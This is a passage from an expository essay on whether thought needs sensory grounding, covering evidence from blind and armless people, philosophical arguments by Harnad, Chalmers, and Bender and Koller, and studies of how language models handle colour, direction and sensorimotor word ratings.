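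Touch may explain some of what blind people know. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people used gestures less often than sighted people when asked to convey animals or objects too large to handle, but just as often for things they could hold. The body therefore seems to affect the details of what people learn, even when they can learn the basics without it.

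### Judging hand movements without having hands

Blind people lack a sense but can still act. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied people who could see but were born without arms, or with very short ones, to test motor simulation theories. According to these theories, we recognise other people's actions by unconsciously imitating them. When a woman watches someone reach for a cup, her motor system rehearses a reach, and this is supposed to tell her what the other person is about to do. If the theories are right, someone who has never had arms should have trouble recognising a reach, because they cannot rehearse one.

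Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments in which people born without fully developed arms watched arm and hand movements. Apart from some variation between individuals, they perceived, predicted, understood and remembered the movements as efficiently as other people did. They also had a common illusion, in which a moving arm seems slightly further along its path than it is. Like other people, they did not have the illusion when it would have put the arm in an awkward position, although they had never felt such a position themselves.

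In a later study by the same researchers, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), people born without arms watched animations that reduced a moving person to a few points of light. They were significantly less accurate at recognising arm movements than leg movements. When they watched someone mime hand actions instead, they recognised the actions as efficiently as other people did. Having arms may therefore help a person recognise a gesture in poor visibility, such as fog, but it is not necessary in good light.

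Other results also suggest that the body contributes something. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, asked people whether a pictured hand was a left or a right one. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later. People who grew up with a normal body also often become worse at recognising actions after damage to brain areas involved in movement.

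This last finding is compatible with the study of people born without arms if most people use their motor system to recognise actions but do not have to. Someone who has always had arms may come to rely on that system and struggle without it. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, which concerns people whose faces have been paralysed from birth, draws a similarly limited conclusion. Some of them recognise expressions as well as anybody, which shows that imitation is not necessary, but they may have compensated by becoming unusually good at reading faces by sight.

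### Children who could hardly explore

The psychologist Jean Piaget held that infants build their first knowledge of objects by acting on them. A child who repeatedly drops a spoon from a high chair is learning about spoons and how things fall. If such exploration is necessary, children who can barely move should lag behind in their thinking.

Spinal muscular atrophy weakens the muscles, often so early that a child never crawls or walks, which makes it a test of whether learning depends on moving around. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues reported on 96 children and adolescents with the condition. Their average IQ was about 110, slightly higher than that of healthy children of the same age, and the adolescents did particularly well on verbal tests. The researchers suggested that the children had made up for their physical restrictions by acquiring knowledge in other ways.

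The evidence is less encouraging for the most severe form, in which children never sit up and many need a ventilator. In 2017 Graziela Polido and colleagues asked such children to match pictures using their gaze, and the children were slower and less accurate than healthy children. Lack of movement may be the cause, but so may illness, missed schooling or an effect of the disease on the brain. Children in the larger study could usually sit, use their hands a little and watch other people. Their parents also brought them things, so they could see a spoon fall without dropping it themselves.

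### Two kittens in a carousel

The classic evidence that movement matters to learning is an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness at one end of a beam. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end, which carried it through the same turns. Both kittens saw much the same striped walls go by, but only the one walking controlled what it saw.

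The researchers then put each kitten on a narrow bridge with a shallow drop on one side and what looked like a deep one on the other. The walkers stepped down on the shallow side in every trial, while their partners did so only about half the time. The partners also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. Seeing alone had not taught them to guide their movements by sight.

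The kitten experiment supports the developmental claim for knowing how to do things, at least in cats. But the passive kittens behaved normally after two days of running about in the light, so the loss was temporary. Boredom may also have contributed to the loss. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens which couldn't walk around but watched toy cars racing on a track also learned to avoid the deep side. Nobody tested whether the kittens in the gondola knew what anything was. The experiment also didn't test explanation or language, where the evidence from people goes against the developmental claim.

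### Sentences and arm movements

Psychologists have looked for a more direct connection between movement and language. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the direction the sentence implied, so they said yes to "Open the drawer" more quickly when that meant pulling the hand back. The effect also appeared with sentences about telling someone a story, where no object is handed over. Researchers called it the action-sentence compatibility effect, and many cited it as evidence that we understand sentences partly by preparing to act.

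Eighteen laboratories reported in 2022 that they had tried to repeat one version of the experiment, using a plan published in advance. Glenberg and Kaschak took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Another version might still show the effect, but the original finding is now weak evidence.

Words like "kick" produce activity in the brain's motor areas, but *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that much of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't settle whether understanding depends on the body. People who have lacked a sense or a limb from birth show whether anyone can understand without it. They are better evidence on that question than reaction times that differ by a few hundredths of a second.

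### How much of the developmental claim is left

The developmental claim is false for people if it means that each concept has to come through the sense or limb that normally supplies it. Blind adults understand how colour works, and people born without arms can tell what a reaching hand is about to do. The claim holds up better for skills. Madeleine could not recognise a fork by touch, however much she read, until she started to handle things.

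A weaker version says that people need some bodily experience, though it hardly matters which. None of these cases can refute it, because people born blind have hands, those born without arms have eyes, and Madeleine could hear, speak and feel. They also had other people who patiently told them things. The weaker version may well be true of human beings, since a child with no senses could not learn a language from anybody.

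All of them also had a human brain, which may provide some of what people otherwise get from experience. *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex* (Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2017) reports that people born without hands have the usual region of visual cortex that responds to both hands and tools. Their own experience of using tools by hand cannot have produced this region. It may have evolved over many generations of ancestors who had hands, in which case people can do without that experience partly because their ancestors had it.

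A machine has no such ancestors, so we can't infer from Madeleine's case that a program could learn as she did from books alone. But her case and the others remove a common reason for thinking it impossible, which is that nobody could understand colour without seeing it or reaching without having arms. Experiments can test how well language models handle words about colour. It is harder to test whether something could think with no senses at all, because no person has ever been in that position, and philosophers have had to imagine such a person.

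## Imagined minds that think without sensing

Many researchers deny that language models can think because the models have no senses. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore language models lack genuine thought.

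One could dispute the claim that language models lack senses, since text is a kind of input and many models now also process images and sound. Chalmers mainly attacks the premise that thought requires sensing. That idea is much older than computers. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, and Hume traced all simple ideas back to impressions.

Chalmers calls this premise the sense-thought thesis. It holds that, necessarily, anyone who thinks at a given time could sense at that time or earlier. The words "or earlier" allow for a woman who loses all her senses at 40 and goes on thinking. "Necessarily" extends the thesis to every possible thinker, and it must be that broad to support an argument about machines. Aquinas accepted it only for human beings, because he believed that angels think without senses.

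Chalmers defines sensing broadly. Input from outside, sensory experience and picture-like representation each count, as do bodily senses such as feeling where one's legs are. This makes the thesis easier to defend, so a counterexample to it is more significant.

### Harnad's dictionary

The modern version of the premise comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He started from John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers are perfect, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either.

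Harnad asked how symbols could come to mean something to the system that uses them. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. You might manage if you already spoke another language. People who decipher ancient scripts succeed because they already have a language and know what people tend to write about. But Harnad thought that if Chinese were your first language, you would go from one meaningless string to another forever.

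His solution was to connect some words to the senses. A person who looks at horses forms inner copies of the shapes they cast on the eye, which let her tell one horse from another. She also learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" becomes a name for whatever has those features. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn to pick out such features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected to the senses in this way, she can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra she sees.

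Harnad therefore required a separate sensory link for only some words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words need one. In 2016 Harnad and his colleagues estimated that about 1% of a dictionary's words would be enough to define all the others.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI and hoped to solve the problem, while Searle's criticism also covered neural networks. People often treat the two arguments as the same. Searle thought that adding cameras would not give a machine understanding, because they would only pass more symbols into the room. If he was right, putting a program in a robot would not make it understand, so his argument does not support the view that machines need bodies. Harnad's argument does support that view if symbols can acquire meaning only through the senses.

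### The floating man

Avicenna, an eleventh-century Persian philosopher, imagined a man whom God creates in an instant, fully grown and floating in still air. His eyes are covered, and his limbs are spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna was sure that this man would affirm that he existed, but not that he had limbs or that anything existed outside him. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Later writers used the case to argue that a person can be aware of himself without any knowledge from the senses.

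Avicenna's man is an imperfect example of thinking without senses. His eyes are covered, but he still has the capacity to see. He may also feel the position of his arms, or picture things. At most, the case suggests that a person can think while his senses are idle. It has no bearing on the developmental claim, because the man begins life with an adult mind and never has to learn to think.

### Pure thinkers

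Chalmers improves on the example with what he calls a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense or form mental images. He knows of no such human, and expects that a baby born without any senses, including bodily ones, would never develop the ability to think. His candidate for a pure thinker is an AI system with no inputs or outputs.

The system might think only about arithmetic. It could judge that one plus one is two, and later prove that there are infinitely many primes. For the proof, it multiplies together the primes on any finite list and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list. With 2, 3 and 5, for example, the result is 31, which is itself a new prime. This reasoning doesn't seem to depend on having seen or touched anything.

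Chalmers argues that if we can conceive of a being that thinks without sensing, and see no evident contradiction, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise. Scientists might find such a reason by discovering that all thinking consists of some process that requires senses, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. A clear liquid with a different composition is not water, even if it looks like water. Similarly, a machine that did arithmetic without senses would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking works like our concept of water, and adds that a machine that could schmink would in many ways be as good as one that could think.

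He then looks for an existing theory that would supply the hidden essence. Each candidate has a strong version, about all thought, and a weak version, about some thought. Only a strong version would rule out pure thinkers, and he finds only the weak ones convincing:

- Concept empiricism holds that concepts consist partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".
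- Externalism holds that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has another composition, XYZ. People there mean XYZ by "water", even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. It is hard to construct a similar story about "plus".
- According to the extended mind thesis, a tool such as a notebook can be part of a person's thinking. Chalmers proposed this himself, with Andy Clark. But they argued for it by comparing the notebook with ordinary memory, and so took for granted that some thinking happens without tools.
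- Theories of the embodied and enactive mind hold that bodily processes or movements are part of thinking. Judging whether you can jump across a stream may well work like that, but the proof about primes seems to need only mental acts.

Chalmers calls these arguments quick and far from conclusive, but they do show that a defender of the constitutive claim needs more than evidence that the body contributes to our concepts of pans, kicks or kettles. Such evidence supports a weak thesis, and no amount of it would establish the strong one.

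### What a pure thinker could and could not think

A pure thinker could have logical concepts such as "and" and "therefore", and also "I", "judge", "object", "part", "cause", "law" and "chance". It could use these concepts to think Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and to speculate about the world beyond itself. For example, it might suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that three quantities exist and are related by a certain law. If it could observe its own thinking, it might even develop a small science of why one thought follows another.

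A pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and probably not "walking" or "dancing". It could not know how to ride a bicycle. It could not point to anything and think "that one". It could not think of Barack Obama in particular, only of whoever fits a certain abstract description. Chalmers finds space a harder case. A pure thinker could understand space through the equations of physics, but it might lack the idea of space that comes from looking around a room. It could perhaps get an idea of time by noticing that its thoughts come one after another.

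Chalmers describes such a mind as largely "structuralist", meaning that it would know how things are related but not what they are like. It could learn that orange lies between red and yellow, but not how any of them looks. This raises a problem that the mathematician Max Newman noticed in 1928 in Bertrand Russell's similar view of physics. A purely abstract pattern fits too many things. For example, "one quantity doubles when the other doubles" is true of the weight and volume of water, and of the price and number of stamps. Chalmers's pure thinker has the concepts of cause and law, which rule out some of the unintended matches. Even so, its thoughts about the outside world would have very little content, and with no input it would have almost no way to find out whether they were true.

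### What language adds

A language model has far more information to draw on, because people have told it things. Chalmers therefore imagines a second being, a pure thinker/talker, which receives and produces language but has no other senses. Words reach it directly, as text reaches a computer, rather than as sounds or shapes on a page.

Through testimony, this being gains most of what the pure thinker lacked. It can learn scientific laws and historical facts from people who know them. After reading that Obama comes from Hawaii and became president in 2009, it can think about Obama himself, much as we can think about people we know only from newspapers. If someone says "That man is hungry", it can think about the same man by relying on the speaker, who can see him.

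A mind that thinks without sensing would still understand "red" only partially. Chalmers compares it to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves and sees a tomato, she gains a new concept. Chalmers doubts that this concept would let her answer any new questions if she were a perfect reasoner. A real scientist might find some questions easier. So the performance claim could be false even where the constitutive claim is true, as it may be for colour.

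What people born blind know about colour fits this picture quite well. But they have other senses, so they don't show that a mind with no senses could begin to think or talk, and that part of the argument still rests on imagination.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argued that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to work out that intention, and intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open.

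They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at noticing patterns and in time can predict how B will answer. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

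The octopus does well at small talk, which mostly needs only to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. He writes "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that, and A may well be satisfied, since she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here because he would have to connect words with real things and reason about those things.

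They tried a similar request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five answers was eight. They thought this sum was probably beyond any model trained only on text.

The octopus example makes two arguments easy to confuse. The first is about what meaning is. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system that encounters the world only through language cannot grasp it, and even a perfect answer about the bear would not change that. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls this argument convincing under some definitions of "meaning" but not all. The second is a prediction about performance, that such a system will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, and tests can refute it.

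### How critics answer the octopus

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches the paper to undergraduates, notes in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) that small networks have since learned to add whole numbers from text, contrary to the prediction. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could not visit or move the planets but worked out their motions from patterns of light. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest theory of the world above the water that would explain the messages. If it can feel the tides, it might notice which words appear at high tide and build on that.

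Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus couldn't keep answering well without learning meaning, because people always have new things to say and it would need to memorise infinitely many responses. But Guerzhoy's octopus instead builds a theory that lets it work out answers to messages it has never seen.

The octopus may also fail simply because he has read so little, since the islanders' small talk might never mention bears. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) imagines that he has also been listening to the transatlantic internet cable for some 20 years. Bender and Koller say that the amount of form makes no difference, which is true if the question is what counts as meaning. But it matters a great deal to A, because an octopus who had read thousands of accounts of bear attacks could tell her something useful, as current chatbots can. Chatbots are not a clean test of learning from form alone,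 however, because their developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers and often on pictures, and Bender and Koller made an exception for systems that learn from more than form.

Another reply concerns the definition. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) describes a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but Gödel actually proved this. Luke sends the sentence to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

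Unlike the ants, Luke got the name from a writer, who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano. Similarly, many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on people who can. A language model's training text comes from the same chains. If the model counts as a member of the community that uses these words, its words refer too. Chalmers uses this point to explain how a thinker/talker could think about Obama. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model is a member. To count as one, it may need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, which a child has and an ant does not.

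This is a good reply to the claim that the words of a mind without senses are about nothing, since the octopus got "coconut" from people who have eaten coconuts. But reference is easy to achieve, as Luke's case shows, and it wouldn't help the octopus with the bear. For that he needs to know how sticks, bears and frightened people behave. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses a further possibility, that a model represents the world because relations among its inner states match relations among things, as distances on a map match distances between towns. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models' inner states match the world in this way.

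### Objections to Chalmers

Being able to imagine something is weak evidence that it is possible. For centuries people imagined constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses, until Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody could. Perhaps we find pure thinkers easy to imagine only because we know so little about how thinking works. Chalmers can reply that he merely presumes that what is conceivable is possible, and that evidence could overturn this presumption. The sense-thought thesis rules out every possible thinker without senses, so its defenders need to give a reason, as Lindemann did. This reply is fair, but it makes his result provisional, since he has shown only that nobody has yet given a good reason to think pure thinkers are impossible.

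Concept empiricists believe they have such a reason. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou holds that when we think about something, the brain partly re-enacts the states it was in when we perceived it. He and the philosopher Jesse Prinz apply this even to abstract and mathematical concepts. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes one of Barsalou's arguments, the transduction problem, which is the difficulty of explaining how the brain would translate what we perceive into symbols that have nothing to do with the senses. If there are no such symbols, a being without senses has no concepts to think with.

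The transduction problem arises only for minds that perceive, so it doesn't apply to a pure thinker. The evidence about concepts comes from humans, and Chalmers notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts that don't depend on the senses. The philosopher Fred Adams argued that even in people, the experiments show only that perception plays a causal role. *In defence of embodied cognition* (Letheby, 2012) is a reply to Adams.

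An empiricist can still ask Harnad's question of why the pure thinker's symbol for "two" means two if its symbols connect only with one another. The best answer is that some concepts may consist only of such connections. Someone understands "and" if she can infer "it is raining" and "it is cold" from "it is raining and it is cold", and can infer the combined sentence from the two separate ones. She doesn't also need to see an object that the word names. Numbers may be similar, since they have their place in a system of counting and adding. The concept of a horse involves more than connections between symbols, so Harnad's dictionary remains a problem for a mind that has only symbols and no contact with people who have seen horses.

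Enactivists regard cognition as the activity of a living being that maintains itself, so they would object that Chalmers takes judging a proposition to be true as the standard case of thinking. They see such judgment as a late and specialised achievement that grew out of finding food and avoiding harm. Dreyfus could have raised a related doubt about whether the arithmetic machine thinks at all, because nothing matters to it. It has no reason to care whether it proves something about primes or adds 1 to itself forever.

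Chalmers's best reply is that an ability's origin need not be part of what the ability is. Judgment may have grown out of coping in animals, but a machine might acquire it another way. Even if enactivists reserve the word "thinking" for living beings, the machine can still prove its theorem. The objection about caring is harder to answer, because a thinker must somehow select its next thought and Chalmers doesn't describe what would do the selecting. An engineer could give the machine a goal, such as finding shorter proofs, but an enactivist would say the goal belongs to the engineer.

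### Other arguments against machine thought

If Chalmers is right, a lack of senses does not by itself prevent a machine from thinking. He does not claim that any language model thinks, and he lists several objections that his argument does not address, including that thought requires biology, that language models are not conscious, and that they have no intention to communicate. A machine could pass every test about arithmetic and still not think for one of those reasons.

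Philosophers now also debate whether language models think. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued that they do not, on grounds of rationality rather than the senses. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject that argument but suggest that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, with one idea calling up the next. Such a mind would be very different from the pure thinker, which follows a proof because each step supports the next.

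## Language models and the concepts that come from sensing and moving

A language model that takes in only text resembles Chalmers's thinker/talker. Researchers can therefore use such models to test some of what philosophers could only imagine, starting with how much a learner can find out about colour, smell or movement from text.

### How text can carry a colour wheel

People tend to mention colours near the things that have them. Suppose someone counts how often three colour words appear close to three other words in a large collection of text, and gets these results for every 10,000 uses of each colour word (the numbers are invented):

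| | flame | autumn | sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| orange | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| blue | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Each row can be treated as a point in a space with three dimensions. The distance between red and orange is then

√((8 − 6)² + (5 − 8)² + (1 − 0)²) = √14 ≈ 3.7

By the same calculation, red and blue are 10.8 apart, and orange and blue are 12.1 apart. On a colour wheel with red at 0°, orange at 30° and blue at 240°, red and orange are 30° apart, red and blue 120°, and orange and blue 150°, which is the same order. A person could do the counting that produces this order without ever having seen a colour.

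A language model doesn't keep a table of counts, but it learns to predict words from the words around them. As a result, words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that the model uses for words. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the embeddings of 18 colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances correspond to how different two colours look to people. They placed each word at the average position of the colour samples that 51 people had given that name. Then they ranked the pairs of colours by similarity, once from the embeddings and once from CIELAB, and measured how well the rankings agreed:

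τ = (comparisons in the same order − comparisons in the opposite order) / all comparisons

In the invented example every comparison agrees, so τ is 1. For BERT, a Google model from 2018, the best result with colour words in sentences from the web was 0.26, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 63% of comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the agreement disappeared. Statistics about which words occur within three places of each colour word gave 0.17, so finding some of the structure doesn't require a neural network.

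The researchers got a much closer match with a second method, which fits a linear formula to convert embeddings into positions in colour space. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) avoided such a formula in its own comparison because it distorts distances and easily overfits when there are only about 20 colours. Abdou and colleagues had guarded against overfitting by also testing the formula on shuffled colours, but their 330 samples still shared only 18 names. The safer conclusion is that these early models learned a rough map of colour from text.

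Even a rough map counts against the developmental claim, at least for knowledge of how colours are related. It doesn't affect the constitutive claim, because Chalmers already accepted that a mind without senses could have this kind of structural knowledge.

### Compass directions in a rotated world

A model can learn from text that "north" and "south" are opposites, but knowing which way to walk when someone says "north" seems to need a connection with the world. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model given a few such connections could work out the rest. They gave language models small grids of zeros with a single 1, and labelled each grid with the direction of the 1. After seeing examples of north and east, for instance, the model had to label grids for south and west.

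GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave the right compass direction as its most probable answer 30% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing among the eight directions. The right answer was among its three most probable ones 60% of the time. The smaller GPT-2 models did little or no better than guessing.

GPT-3 might have seen similar grids on the web and remembered the labels, so the researchers also rotated the directions. If someone points a lost walker east and tells her that it is north, she will conclude that south is to the west, because she knows that south is opposite north. GPT-3 scored 29% in the rotated worlds, almost the same as before. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations between them, it scored 8%. The pattern was similar for colours. The model saw number codes mainly for shades of red and had to name shades of blue. It scored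 23% with the real codes, 21% with rotated ones and 11% with random ones.

The scores are low, even with generous scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But they suggest an answer to Harnad's worry about a dictionary whose words lead only to other words. If a model has already learned from text how the directions are related, it may need only one or two examples to connect them all with something outside the text. However, the "world" in this experiment was a grid of characters, and the task involved no physical movement.

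### Rating words for smell, touch and movement

Colour and direction are unusually orderly, so success with them may not extend to ordinary concepts. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of about 4,442 English words, from "flower" to "justice", taken from two existing collections. The Glasgow Norms contain ratings from 829 people on seven scales that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. The Lancaster Norms contain ratings from 3,500 people on six scales for sensing and five for moving, such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it or through an action of the torso.

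The researchers gave four models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini) the same instructions, except for one phrase. When asked how much "you" experience a thing by smelling it, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it that way.

People disagree about such questions, so a model that differs from a particular person is not necessarily unusual. The researchers therefore tested whether one run of a model agreed with one person less than two people agree with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

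| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sensing and moving | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensing | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Moving | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models did much worse on sensing and moving, where only GPT-4 had any success. Its ratings for sight, touch and movements of the hand and arm agreed with a person's ratings slightly better than two people's ratings agreed with each other. It did worst on hearing.

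This measure takes one scale at a time, so it misses similarities that span several. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. The researchers therefore treated a word's ratings on all six sensory scales as a point, calculated the distances between words, and compared each model's distances with each person's. They did the same for the other two groups of scales. Taken together, the OpenAI models agreed with people only slightly less on the sensory scales than on the scales unrelated to sensing or moving, but far less on the movement scales. The Google models did about equally badly on sensing and moving.

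Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, so a model has little to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second could support the constitutive or developmental claim. If the information is merely scarce, better text would help.

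The researchers collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023. They later found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4, and took this as support for their conclusion that models still have trouble with sensing and moving.

### What a different rating means

A model that rates "flower" differently from most people may still understand flowers. The ratings concern how people experience flowers, and someone could know how to grow, arrange and sell them without knowing how strongly the average rater associates them with the torso. A person born without a sense of smell might give unusual ratings too, but we wouldn't say she had no concept of a flower.

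The ratings therefore test only how well a model predicts what people say about their own experience. GPT-3.5's failures support the performance claim for that task, and GPT-4's results two thirds of the way through the sensory scales weaken it. Neither model's score can settle the constitutive claim, because even a model with perfect ratings would only be predicting how roses smell to people.

Poor ratings matter more when they lead to other mistakes. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) reports that models judged the familiarity of metaphors about the mind well, but physical ones only moderately well. Their ratings of how easily a metaphor brings an image to mind differed most from people's for the most vivid metaphors. A novelist who asked a model which metaphors readers would picture easily might therefore get bad advice.

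### Listing what comes to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the most capable available that spring. They asked each model for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. An AI system then sorted the answers into four groups: sensing and moving, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For "justice", a person might mention the anger of being cheated, which counts as an emotion, while "law" is a verbal association.

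The researchers measured whether models and people used each group for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two panels of people. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models matched people no better, and models from different companies were more like one another than like people. A second experiment with 236 other abstract words gave similar results.

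Comparing models with panels of people makes the difference between models and people look larger than it is. When about thirty people pool their answers, individual quirks average out, and in the second experiment two such panels would agree at 0.91. The standard formula for the reliability of averages implies that a single person would agree with a panel at only about 0.48. The best model in that experiment reached 0.36, even after the researchers averaged ten runs. That is about 0.12 below the estimate for one person, compared with 0.55 below the figure for two panels.

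The models' correlations for concrete words ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, far below the human figure of 0.92. The paper nonetheless presents the gap as specific to abstract words, because the models did better on concrete ones.

When the researchers instead asked for ratings of 751 nouns, with the scale stated in the question, the models came much closer to people. The strongest reached an average of 0.76. The paper estimates the human ceiling at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so this model was either somewhat short of people or almost level with them. Larger models were generally better at this task. The results for three of the newest models show how much depends on the question:

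| Model | Free listing, 293 abstract nouns | Ratings for the senses | Ratings for motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The weakness in sensory ratings that researchers found in 2023 had therefore largely disappeared by 2026, at least on these scales. Motion remained a problem, but Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller Google model, scored 0.69 on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to have learned less about movement than Gemma, so part of the problem may be how models interpret the question of how far they relate a word to self-motion.

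Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small Gemma models and found features whose activity rose and fell with people's ratings. Some of these features tracked sensory scales where the models' own answers were poor. So a model can contain some information that it gives only when asked, and other information that it fails to use even then.

The fact that models don't mention sensations and feelings spontaneously does not support the performance claim. The instruction was to list whatever came to mind, so no answer was wrong, and a lawyer might also say "court" before "anger". A better test would give a model a task in which a sensory fact matters but nobody mentions it, such as suggesting a snack to eat in a silent library. If the model recommends crisps, yet answers correctly when asked whether they are noisy, it has knowledge that it doesn't apply. That failure would support the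 performance claim.

### Training a model on people's ratings

If text leaves gaps in a model's knowledge of the senses, engineers could try to fill them without giving the model senses. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. As in the earlier study, they calculated distances between words from the ratings and compared the model's distances with people's. Training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72.

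Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model had not just memorised facts about English vocabulary. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's map of movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. Taste improved least because most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so nearly all the ratings were close to zero and gave the model little to learn from.

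A few thousand ratings contain no direct information about words that aren't among them, so the model must have learned much of what it needed from its earlier training, and then learned from the ratings how to use that knowledge. The model also improved far less at rating words when the researchers gave the training as questions and answers, which makes this explanation more likely. If it had gained a general understanding of sensation, the format should have mattered less.

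This is evidence against the developmental claim if the claim is about predicting what people sense. A learner with no nose can match human judgements about smell more closely by studying reports from people who have one, though the improvement depends on those people.

### Human-like concepts from text alone

A different group, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, they argue that predicting text is enough to produce many important features of human concepts. They used models trained only to predict text, which makes this a cleaner test than one with a chatbot.

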